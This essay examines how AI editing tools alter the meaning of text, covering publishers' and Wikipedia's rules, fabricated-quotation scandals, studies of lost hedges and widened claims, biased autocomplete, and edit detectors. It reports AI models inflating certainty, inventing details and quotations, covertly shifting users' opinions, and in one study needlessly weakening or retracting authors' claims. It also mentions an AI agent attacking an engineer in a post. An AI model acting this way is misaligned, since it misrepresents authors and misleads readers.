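Removing stumbles from the cyclist's words seems harmless, and plenty of reporters do it with quotations. But if the program had also dropped his "I think", the quotation would have become an outright admission of fault, and he isn't there to object. Even a tidied quotation that matches the draft could still be wrong, because the draft contains only what the witness remembered him saying.

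A line disclosing that AI was used hardly helps, because readers can't tell from it whether the program corrected two spellings or invented a bystander. A useful note would have to list the details the program invented, such as the weather, and a writer who knew they were invented would delete them.

Text, unlike photographs, also lets a person accept a detail that the program suggested. The witness might read that the road was wet and think, yes, it was. This is riskier than a columnist adopting a harsher adjective, because suggestions can shape what people remember, and an investigator can't tell whether the wet road came from the witness's memory or from the program. If the program had asked him what the road was like, his answer would have been much better evidence.

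### What the written rules allow

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors accepted a ban on using large language models to create articles, 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The earlier guideline covered only new articles generated from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The new one also covers rewriting existing articles.

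The guideline has two exceptions. The first is for editors who want help with their own prose. The version of Wikipedia's *Writing articles with large language models* from the week of the vote let them ask a model to "suggest refinements" and use some of them after review, as long as the model added no content of its own. By 27 March the wording had become "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The change is sensible, since "refinements" could be read to include a new paragraph. The guideline also warns editors that a model may go beyond the request and change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

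That warning shows that Wikipedia treats published sources as the original. Articles are supposed to contain only what those sources support, so an editor can check a polished sentence against the source as well as the earlier draft. Anyone who opened the source would notice if a program had changed "may have fallen" to "fell."

The second exception, translation, works for the same reason, because anyone who reads both languages can compare the translation with the original article. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that the editor must know the foreign language well enough to confirm the translation, remove anything the model made up and check the original article's sources. Under Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guidance, editors can keep raw machine output in their own pages or drafts while they work on it, but must immediately tag it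 for review by someone skilled in both languages.

Academic publishers rely more on disclosure, and they have been changing how much of it they ask for. Springer Nature, a large publisher of scientific journals, had an earlier policy called *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*. Under it, authors didn't have to declare AI copyediting, which covered the readability, style, grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone of text that a human had written. Including tone made the exemption broad, because a program could easily treat a scientist's caution as a fault of tone. The publisher's current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks authors to declare AI copyediting.

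In August 2026, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) summarised the publisher's rules as traffic lights. Polishing the language is green. "Extensive copy editing or writing support" is amber, so authors must check the result and disclose the help. Fabricated data and citations are red. The publisher doesn't explain where polishing stops and extensive copy editing starts, so it has the same problem Campbell's photo editors had with "minor" and "excessive" toning.

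It does give a partial answer by describing green uses as likely to be reversible and verifiable and to introduce no new intellectual content. An author who keeps her draft can reverse any change, but only if she notices it. Oddly, the publisher has a clearer test of degree for pictures. Authors may adjust brightness and contrast as long as the changes don't obscure original information, but there's no matching rule against obscuring a "may" or a "perhaps" in the text.

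STM (2025), the trade association of academic publishers, recommends that publishers go through a list of AI-assisted activities and decide which ones authors may use and which they must declare. Two large machine-learning conferences have different rules. In 2025 NeurIPS didn't ask authors to document spell checkers or grammar suggestions. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use in every paper, where authors must disclose help with hypotheses, proofs, interpretation and translation. It only recommends disclosing that AI edited the paper for readability or drafted parts of it.

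ICLR seems to care more about who had the ideas than who wrote the sentences, which is reasonable for research papers. But this leaves a gap, because a model that drafts the discussion section also determines how confidently the findings are stated, and that is partly interpretation.

In 2023, Amazon began requiring people who publish their own books through its Kindle service to disclose AI-generated content. A book counted as "AI-generated" if an AI tool had created the text, images or translation, even if the author had edited the result heavily. If the author had created the content and used AI to edit or improve it, the book was "AI-assisted" and the author didn't have to tell Amazon.

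Amazon's rule therefore depends on who wrote the first version. If a memoirist writes a draft, and a program rewrites every sentence and invents a detail about burnt toast, her book counts as AI-assisted. If another memoirist has a program draft a chapter from her notes and then corrects every detail against her diary, her book counts as AI-generated, though it is probably more accurate. Amazon's distinction is useful for counting machine-written books, but it is a poor test of whether a book is accurate.

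In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text a human wrote. The mark allows minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. It helps readers who want to support human writers, but it doesn't show that a book is accurate, because a human author can still invent a quotation.

Publications' rules range from near-total bans to supervised use. In May 2026, The New York Times reminded its freelancers not to submit anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI, according to a memo reproduced in Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers*. They also can't put their drafts into such tools, so submitting a draft after a chatbot corrected its spelling would break both rules. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* treats anything a generative tool produces as "unvetted source material" that a human editor must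 oversee and approve. That is a good approach because AI output, like an anonymous tip, can be well written and still wrong.

### Who answers for the text?

These rules differ on copyediting, but nearly all of them hold a human responsible for the result. This is the responsibility test, which is met when a named person or body has reviewed the result and answers for it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, a large repository of research papers, wrote in May 2026 that each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

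The test is attractive for writing because it can be applied without an original. It also fits the way people read. Readers take a byline to mean that somebody takes responsibility for the text, and they don't normally ask whether an editor rewrote a paragraph.

But this test treats all six edits to the witness statement alike. If the witness reads and signs the new version, they all pass, including the woman's shout, and if he doesn't, they all fail, including the corrected spelling. The test is therefore only as good as the review, and reading a text to see whether it sounds right is a poor way to review it. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the obvious errors in his book were caught, but some of those that "read cleanly" survived.

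The American publisher McClatchy uses software to make alternative versions of its journalists' stories for different audiences, and told the journalists that the software doesn't add, change or invent facts. In April 2026 The Sacramento Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against the congressman Eric Swalwell. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers, which amounts to doing with testimony what compositing does with photographs. The reporters who had written the original story reviewed the new version, as McClatchy requires, and missed the error. McClatchy said only that it had been unclear which anonymous witness a statement came from.

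These reporters knew the story better than anyone, but they were looking for mistakes they would never have made themselves. That work is tedious, and the sentence presumably looked like all the others. The technology site CNET had a similar experience earlier, with much weaker software. Its editors expanded and edited AI drafts before publication, but it later corrected 41 of 77 stories, only a small number of them substantially, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*.

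The responsibility test therefore has to specify what the reviewer compares the text with. This is the recording or published source for a quotation, and the original draft, compared change by change, for a polished text. Someone who has read only the finished version can accept the blame for it but hasn't really checked it.

### How false quotations got into print

On 13 February 2026 Ars Technica, an American technology site, published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a post it wrote. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article two days after publication, blamed an AI tool for the quotations and called them "a serious failure of our standards."

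Benj Edwards, one of its two authors, explained what had happened in a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He was working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental tool meant to extract Shambaugh's exact words. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for a direct quotation. He said that he and his colleague had written the article themselves.

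A ban on AI-written articles wouldn't have prevented this, because by Edwards' account no AI wrote the article. Disclosure wouldn't have prevented it either. The content test would have prevented it, because anyone who searched the original for the quoted sentences would not have found them.

The policy that Ars Technica published in April is aimed at this mistake. It allows grammar checks and style suggestions, but reporters can't use AI to "generate, extract, or summarize" anything they attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. Edwards' case supports the ban on extracting, though pulling out quotations is useful when it works. His tool was supposed to do that, and he didn't notice when he ended up with something else.

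Other journalists have made the same mistake. In April 2026 The New York Times published a fabricated quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, called politicians who switched parties "turncoats". It stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The paper explained in its correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that an AI tool had summarised his views and "rendered" the summary "as a quotation". The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, so the memo to freelancers a few days later wouldn't have applied to her.

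Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 newsletter posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Vandermeersch explained that he had worked from AI summaries of reports and should have presented people's words as paraphrases. The CJR writer, whom he had misquoted, replies that there was nothing to paraphrase because she had never said anything of the kind. She seems to be right, since removing quotation marks can correct a fair summary presented as a quotation, but not an opinion the person never expressed.

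The American author Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026, contains nearly every variety. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed, and Rosenbaum later said that 26 had failed checks. The book quotes the journalist Kara Swisher saying words she never said. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations weren't in the book he cited and were also wrong.

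Other quotations were partly genuine. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said what the book quotes, but in a radio interview, not in the book it cites. Like Troilo's Molenbeek picture, her quotation was authentic but attributed to the wrong place. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher, recognised the first half of his quotation but not the second. He thought all of it might be acceptable as a description of his work "without the quotation marks".

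McIntyre's remark shows why quotation marks matter. Readers take them to mean that the words are the speaker's own, so a sentence that is fair as a summary becomes false inside them. This is a simple case of the origin test, which readers and writers already understand without any training in AI.

Rosenbaum had disclosed in his acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude. His book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and he now thinks that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. That could explain the McIntyre quotation, but it less easily explains the Barrett one, because her book apparently had no original passage to fix. Either way, the editors needed to look up each quotation in its source, because reviewing the draft and its changes wouldn't have exposed a quotation that was false from the start.

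Sometimes nobody checks AI-generated text before it is published. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had made it with an AI agent for King Features, a company that supplies content to newspapers. The Sun-Times admitted, in a statement that Tobitt quotes, that it had inserted the section without review by its editorial team. The list fails the responsibility test whatever its contents, because the newspaper couldn't name an editor who had approved it. Checking the titles against a library catalogue would have exposed the nonexistent books.

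### Ban the tool or judge the result?

The best argument for a ban with a few narrow exceptions is that a model can produce a plausible article in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to find out which of its sources support it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's guideline, told Adair that an AI agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a human editor using the same models. Earlier that month, a suspected bot had written several articles. If Wikipedia judged each article on its merits, its volunteers would spend their time checking the output of whoever ran the most agents.

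A ban also means the writer doesn't have to judge whether a rewrite keeps her meaning, which she is the person least able to do. After reading a smooth new version of her own paragraph, she can easily miss that it's slightly stronger than what she meant. For a similar reason, World Press Photo forbids photographers to erase even a lamp post.

The harm falls on people whose text was fine. In March 2026 the Australian site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister. She said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes find better phrasing, and the editor admitted that Crikey hadn't sent her its guidelines beforehand. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, thought instead that AI had written much of one article. If her account is accurate, readers lost four articles even though no one had shown that anything in them was false.

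A ban is also hard to enforce in writing, because there's no equivalent of a camera file to ask for and nobody can reliably prove from the finished text how much a model did. For this reason, Wikipedia's LLM guideline doesn't allow sanctions based on style alone and tells people to check whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies. Anyone enforcing a ban on the tool therefore ends up judging the text.

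arXiv starts there. It allows authors to use AI, and bans them for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a model wrote. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include references that don't exist and a chatbot's offer to make further changes, left in the text.

A rule like this doesn't depend on how the error got in. In November 2026 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial about academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The journal's own editors had written it and couldn't explain why it contained several fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). The publisher didn't have to prove that anyone had used AI.

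The weakness is that most problems are harder to catch than a fake reference, which can be checked by looking for the book. If a model had changed "the results suggest" to "the results show", the paper would contain no incontrovertible evidence of the change. Even fake references take work to check, and research integrity experts who welcomed the penalty told Times Higher Education that it might be impossible to police at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026).

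So a rule based only on the result works where readers can check it, and a ban makes more sense where they can't, or where checking would overwhelm them. Wikipedia has reason to be strict because its volunteers would have to deal with every bad article. A repository that posts papers under their authors' names can be more relaxed. For newspapers, a ban on every use of AI seems broader than the evidence supports, but the narrower ban at Ars Technica covers the step at which Edwards, Vandermeersch and the Times reporter all went wrong. A reporter can also follow it without judging whether a paraphrase is close enough.

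### Ghostwriters and second-language writers

People have long put their names to other people's sentences. Politicians deliver speeches that their staff wrote, and police officers often write out a witness's statement for the witness to read and sign. Hardly anyone calls the signed statement a fake, because the witness is responsible for the account of events, not the wording. It would be strange to accept the officer's help but reject a program's only because it's a program.

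The main difference between an officer and a program is how they fill gaps. An officer who wants to know what the road was like can ask, and she may get into trouble if she makes it up. A program may write "wet" without asking. The same applies to memoirs. A ghostwriter who interviews a retired footballer for twenty hours has recordings, a better original than most memoirists have. If a program drafts the book from those recordings, an editor can check every scene against them. If it drafts the book from a page of career highlights, it has to invent the dressing-room dialogue.

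Writers can also use a helper as an excuse. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette pulled a forthcoming horror novel after people online accused its author of using AI for parts of it. The author denied this and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing’s AI panic is here* (2026). That may well be true, and because the book is a novel, the dispute is mainly about credit. In a work of history, though, the excuse wouldn't be good enough. Readers can't hold an unnamed acquaintance to account, so the author has to answer for the acquaintance's work.

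Second-language writers have the strongest claim to AI help but also the most trouble checking it. A Brazilian chemist whose English is shaky gains a lot from a program that makes her paper readable, and a ban on text that AI has "modified" hurts her far more than it hurts a native English speaker. But she may not notice the difference between "suggest" and "show", or between "may" and "should", and these words determine how strong her claim is. She can read the polished version carefully, sign it in good faith, and still claim more than she found.

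ICLR's rules are rather arbitrary in her case. She must disclose using a model to translate her paper from Portuguese, but disclosure is only recommended if she writes in rough English and has the model smooth it out, though it may change as much. Translation is safer because it leaves a complete draft in a language she knows well, and a colleague who reads both languages can compare the two versions claim by claim. If she writes in English, she can still keep the rough draft and ask a fluent colleague to read only the sentences that state her findings. That might take twenty minutes, and it would catch the changes she is least likely to notice herself.

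## Does AI polishing change what a text says?

Publishers that let authors improve their wording with AI assume that wording can change while the meaning stays the same. This is often true. For example, correcting "ambulence" or splitting an overlong sentence doesn't change the claim. But changing some small words can change it substantially.

Suppose a researcher writes, "The drug may slow memory loss in mice." If a program cuts "may", the sentence no longer allows for the result being a fluke. If it cuts "in mice", most readers will think of human patients. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. A drug that works in mice but fails in people fits the researcher's sentence, but not "The drug slows memory loss."

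*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), which draws on the linguist Ken Hyland's work on scientific articles, likewise treats "may", "suggests" and "is associated with" as words that can define a claim.

Cutting hedges such as "may" is like darkening a photograph until a man disappears into the shadows, because readers can't tell that anything is missing. If the AI program changed only two words, an editor can easily find the lost "may" by checking the draft. If it reworded every sentence, the lost "may" will be one of hundreds of marked changes.

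### Lost hedges and widened claims

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu et al., 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a sentence. Five language models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, not told which was which, judged whether the source or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Certainty shifted in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 24% to 38% of the medical ones. In one case, a radiologist had offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

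The totals probably overstate the harm, because they include slight shifts as well as clear ones. The direction of the shifts is harder to dismiss as chance, because most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Random shifts would go both ways about equally, as two of the models' shifts did on the scientific sentences.

Larger models weren't reliably better. When asked for a newspaper version of the scientific findings, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted the certainty of 75% of the sentences and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 shifted 56%, but the largest GPT model did no better than the smallest. Telling the models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty helped a little, cutting the shifts in scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The remaining shifts raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, which makes the errors less biased overall,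 but each one still misstates how certain the author was.

Dropping a qualifier such as "in mice" makes a claim broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of journal abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it covered a whole category of people without saying how many, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The number rose to 31 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of the same abstracts, 46 in DeepSeek's, 65 in ChatGPT-4o's and 89 in LLaMA 3.3's.

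One of those abstracts reported that two particular doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion didn't mention safety.

The odds of a broad conclusion were also nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in those that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the problem got worse, and DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87.

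These results apply only partly to polishing. Summarizing requires leaving things out, which polishing doesn't, developers have since replaced all ten models, and changing "was associated" to "is associated" is a minor distortion. Widening isn't inevitable either, since the Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals.

If authors polish their papers with models like these, hedges should be getting rarer in print, as they are in machine learning. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in the field's abstracts after language models arrived, while words such as "prove" and "outperform" hardly changed. AI polishing would produce this pattern, but so might a change in writing fashion in a fast-moving field.

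### Too much caution

Some of the newest models make the opposite mistake and weaken claims. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT to hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

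Many of GPT-6-astra's retractions were right. In another test, the prompt mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns, and two PhD students checked the rewrites against the full papers. They agreed on 18 retractions, judging 13 warranted and one unnecessary. A good colleague would also tell an author that she had claimed too much, but would do so in a margin comment. If the model corrects the text itself and she doesn't notice, she puts her name to a conclusion she never reached.

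When asked only to polish, the models added almost no qualifications, and GPT-6-astra retracted 0.2% of the claims even after three rounds. This is the best evidence that a request confined to language can be safe. It's incomplete, though, because the study's main measures count added caution and weakened claims, so they would miss a model that made claims stronger by deleting every "may".

### Rewriting a whole draft

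Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, got a less reassuring result from polishing. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

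The team then plotted every version on a map that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions. The models moved the essays further and in a shared direction, even when the team asked only for grammar fixes.

Vocabulary also affects a map like this, so some of the movement is probably style. The sentences are more convincing evidence that the meaning changed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America wasn't ready. It reversed the student's reason, dropped "perhaps", and left an argument that contradicts itself.

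The results may differ from Liao's because the models that edited the student essays were smaller and older than GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Differences in what each team measured may also play a part. Running the newest models on the 2021 essays would help settle the question.

Abdulhai's team also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily wrote essays that took no side 69% more often than the control group, who had no chatbot. But they chose to rely on it, and people with no strong view on the question may be more likely to let a chatbot write their essay. People who used the chatbot mainly for information and advice wrote essays much like the control group's.

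The changes can add up when a text is rewritten repeatedly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes how small changes in phrasing and detail accumulate when chains of models translate a text back and forth between languages. Limiting the models' randomness and giving them stricter instructions reduced the drift but didn't stop it. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain after one round and 40% after five.

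If each round had made a fifth of the remaining sentences more certain, 67% would have become more certain after five rounds (1 − 0.8⁵). Some sentences therefore seem less likely to change, perhaps because they contain no hedge to remove. An author who polishes a text repeatedly with AI should compare the result with her first draft, because each version may differ only trivially from the one before.

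### Can the writer's own opinion move?

An author can't check a polished text against what she originally meant if her view has changed in the meantime. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people took part in an experiment on writing a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, according to 500 independent judges, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

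Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two experiments on biased autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types. The experiments had 2,582 participants, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported in March 2026.

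Biased AI autocomplete suggestions moved participants' attitudes towards the program's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words, and the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading the same arguments as a list. Warning people beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards didn't reduce the effect.

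In both studies the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, and it offered ideas while people were still writing. A program that corrects the grammar of a finished draft has much less opportunity to offer ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which combines 19 interviews with records of 1,291 co-writing sessions, suggests how this influence works. Writers often started judging suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed what the program had suggested. They didn't notice its influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

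This is a problem for the responsibility test, because a columnist whose opinion has changed can read her column carefully, agree with every word and sign it honestly. If she made notes before opening the program, she could use them to check whether it had changed her mind. She may decide that her new opinion is right, and there's nothing dishonest about that, but she would know that she had been persuaded.

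### Sounding like everyone else

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points or only a rating of how much they agreed with the proposal, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 other people judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write.

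Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike on 22 of 29 qualities. The models changed the weakest writing most. Writers who had sounded unsure gained about 18 points for confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three.

The effect also appears outside politics. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which people wrote less diverse essays when they used a model, and ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the style converged but the core content stayed the same.

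Similarity between AI-polished texts can mislead people only when they treat the texts as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose three witnesses to the road accident polish their statements with the same program, and the phrase "at speed" now appears in all three descriptions of the car taking the corner. An investigator might think that the witnesses agree, or that they have colluded, when the phrase came from the program.

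### When editing brings a text closer to its author

Röttger's experiment also provides some of the best evidence in favour of AI help. Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did. Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and much more informative.

The researchers count any systematic difference between how readers saw the two versions as a distortion, which is a little too strict. If a woman is sure of her view but writes haltingly, a polished paragraph that makes her sound sure may represent her better than her own did. Some of the added confidence that readers saw was probably confidence the writers already had.

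AI assistance also made writers seem more politically extreme to readers, and most writers disliked the idea of that happening. Yet they edited the AI paragraphs only 23% of the time, and in a follow-up study a warning about these effects didn't increase editing. Writers' approval is therefore weak evidence that a program has kept their meaning. The average shift in readers' ratings was smaller when the model had more to work from. It was about 10 points when the model had only the writer's rating or bullet points, and 5 or 6 when it had her full paragraph.

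The evidence on second-language writers is less direct. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high with AI help. The Brazilian chemist would gain from this without misleading anyone who matters, because her readers care about her results, not her native language. But the experiment didn't test whether writers like her can spot a changed claim.

Academics who start from an AI-written text also do reasonably well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people with a computer science background abstracts of 45 published papers to edit. Some got the published abstract and others got one written by GPT-4o, and half were told which they had. Participants earned a bonus if reviewers accepted the edited abstract. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one.

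| Abstract the author started from | Accepted, author not told the source | Accepted, author told the source |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 70.6% | 77.3% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though the rise from 70.6% to 77.3% comes close. Authors who didn't know the source changed an average of 245 characters in the AI abstracts and 310 in the human ones, and they rated the AI abstracts as more readable. Those with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones, so experience may make people less likely to be misled by readable prose.

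The acceptance rates don't show that the abstracts were accurate. Reviewers scored whether an edited abstract did justice to the research, and it was accepted if it scored above 50 out of 100, where 50 meant it was as good as the published abstract. An edit that removed a "may" but made the abstract read better could easily pass.

### Comparing claim by claim

To check whether polishing changed a text's meaning, an editor has to look at each claim separately. Liao and colleagues list the claims in the original paragraph and mark each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. Their list covers only claims in the original, so an editor would also have to look for claims added in the new version.

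Suppose the researcher's draft reads, "The drug may slow memory loss in mice. Two of the twelve animals lost weight." The program returns, "The drug slows memory loss and is well tolerated, which makes it a promising treatment."

| Draft | Polished version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may slow memory loss | The drug slows memory loss | Strengthened |
| The finding is about mice | No mention | Dropped |
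| Two of twelve animals lost weight | The drug is well tolerated | Replaced by a judgement |
| No mention | The drug is a promising treatment | Added |

A person can do this for an abstract in a few minutes, but a long paper may contain hundreds of claims, so authors will want a program to help. Kaliutau tested whether models can do it. He changed one word or phrase in each of 80 passages, such as "some streams" to "all streams" or "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. The models judged each passage with only that change, then with the surrounding sentences also reworded. They then judged the reworded version again with a short checklist of things to look at, including qualifications, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how many altered passages each model wrongly approved.

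| Model doing the checking | One change only | Rest reworded as well | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The middle column is closest to real polishing, and there simply asking for a meaning check worked poorly. DeepSeek approved one passage in which "often" had become "always", calling the change minor, but rejected the same passage when it used the checklist.

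The results in the last column look almost too good. Apart from some passages that differed only in their heading, the test contained no faithful rewrites, so it can't show how often the checklist makes a model reject one. That rate matters because an author who gets thirty false alarms per page will stop reading them. The rewriting model may also have changed other claims by accident. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of its rewrites and found a possible second shift in 20.

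People aren't a perfect standard either. When Belem's team asked 129 people which of two sentences sounded more certain, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team's checking model matched the group's average view better than the typical participant did. Readers can easily agree that deleting "perhaps" makes a sentence sound more certain, but reasonable readers will differ over whether "indicates" is stronger than "suggests".

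Models are much worse at judging whether a change was justified. Liao's team had a model label authors' claims as supported or overstated, using only a list of each paper's methods and results. Two PhD students checked a sample and agreed with none of the 12 "overstated" labels in it.

A sensible approach is for the program to show each changed claim beside the original sentence, and for the author to decide which version she means. For the chemist, the program could explain in Portuguese that "show" is stronger than "suggest", which would deal with the part of the job she finds hardest.

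## Can anyone check afterwards how much AI did?

Comparing two versions claim by claim works only if somebody still has the author's draft. Suppose a magazine lets contributors use AI to correct spelling but not to rewrite whole paragraphs. To check whether an author followed the rule, the editor can run the submitted article through a detector and infer what happened, or ask for a record that the author's software made as the article was written.

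### Scoring a text word by word

Most detectors classify a text as written by either a person or a model. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIXDETECT* that such detectors can't recognise a text that AI has only partly edited. The Brazilian chemist's findings are her own, but many of her phrases come from a program, so either label would mislead a journal. EditLens, a detector from 2025, gives each text a single score for how heavily AI edited it.

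MixDetect, which Bao's team published in September 2026, scores how heavily AI edited each word of a text. To train it, the team paired texts written by people with versions edited by a model. A program lines up the two versions. A word that survives from the original counts as unedited. A word that replaces another counts as edited, with an intensity between 0 and 1 that is higher the more its meaning in context differs from the old word's. A word with no counterpart in the original gets an intensity of 1. A neural network then learns to predict these scores from the edited text alone, so the magazine's editor could use it without the draft.

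The word scores combine into three numbers for the whole text. The scope, Q, is the share of words that AI edited. The intensity, M, is the average size of the change among those words, and the overall magnitude is S = QM. If a program lightly rephrases 60 words of a 100-word paragraph, with an average intensity of 0.2, the magnitude is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If it instead leaves 88 words alone and adds 12 new ones, the magnitude is again 0.12 (0.12 × 1). The two paragraphs have the same magnitude but different scopes, 0.6 and 0.12, and the editor could use the word scores to find the 12 words she should ask about.

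MixDetect is fairly good at finding edited words. Given one edited word and one unedited word picked at random, it ranks the edited one higher 88.5% of the time, so a single highlighted word isn't enough reason to confront an author. It is much worse at judging how far a word has changed. Its average predicted intensity was 0.587 for small changes and 0.730 for large ones, and across replaced words its predictions had a correlation of only 0.384 with the measured intensity, where 1 would be perfect.

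Bao and colleagues also had it sort whole texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, and report a macro-F1 of 0.916. F1 combines precision, P, the share of a detector's positive answers that are right, with recall, R, the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro version averages the F1 of the three groups. A score of 0.916 is high, but it doesn't show which mistakes the detector makes. Labelling a chatbot's essay "AI-edited" does little damage, but putting that label on an essay a woman wrote herself could lose her a commission. Reassuringly, the predicted magnitude hardly changed when people edited other people's writing, so ordinary copy editing shouldn't trigger the detector.

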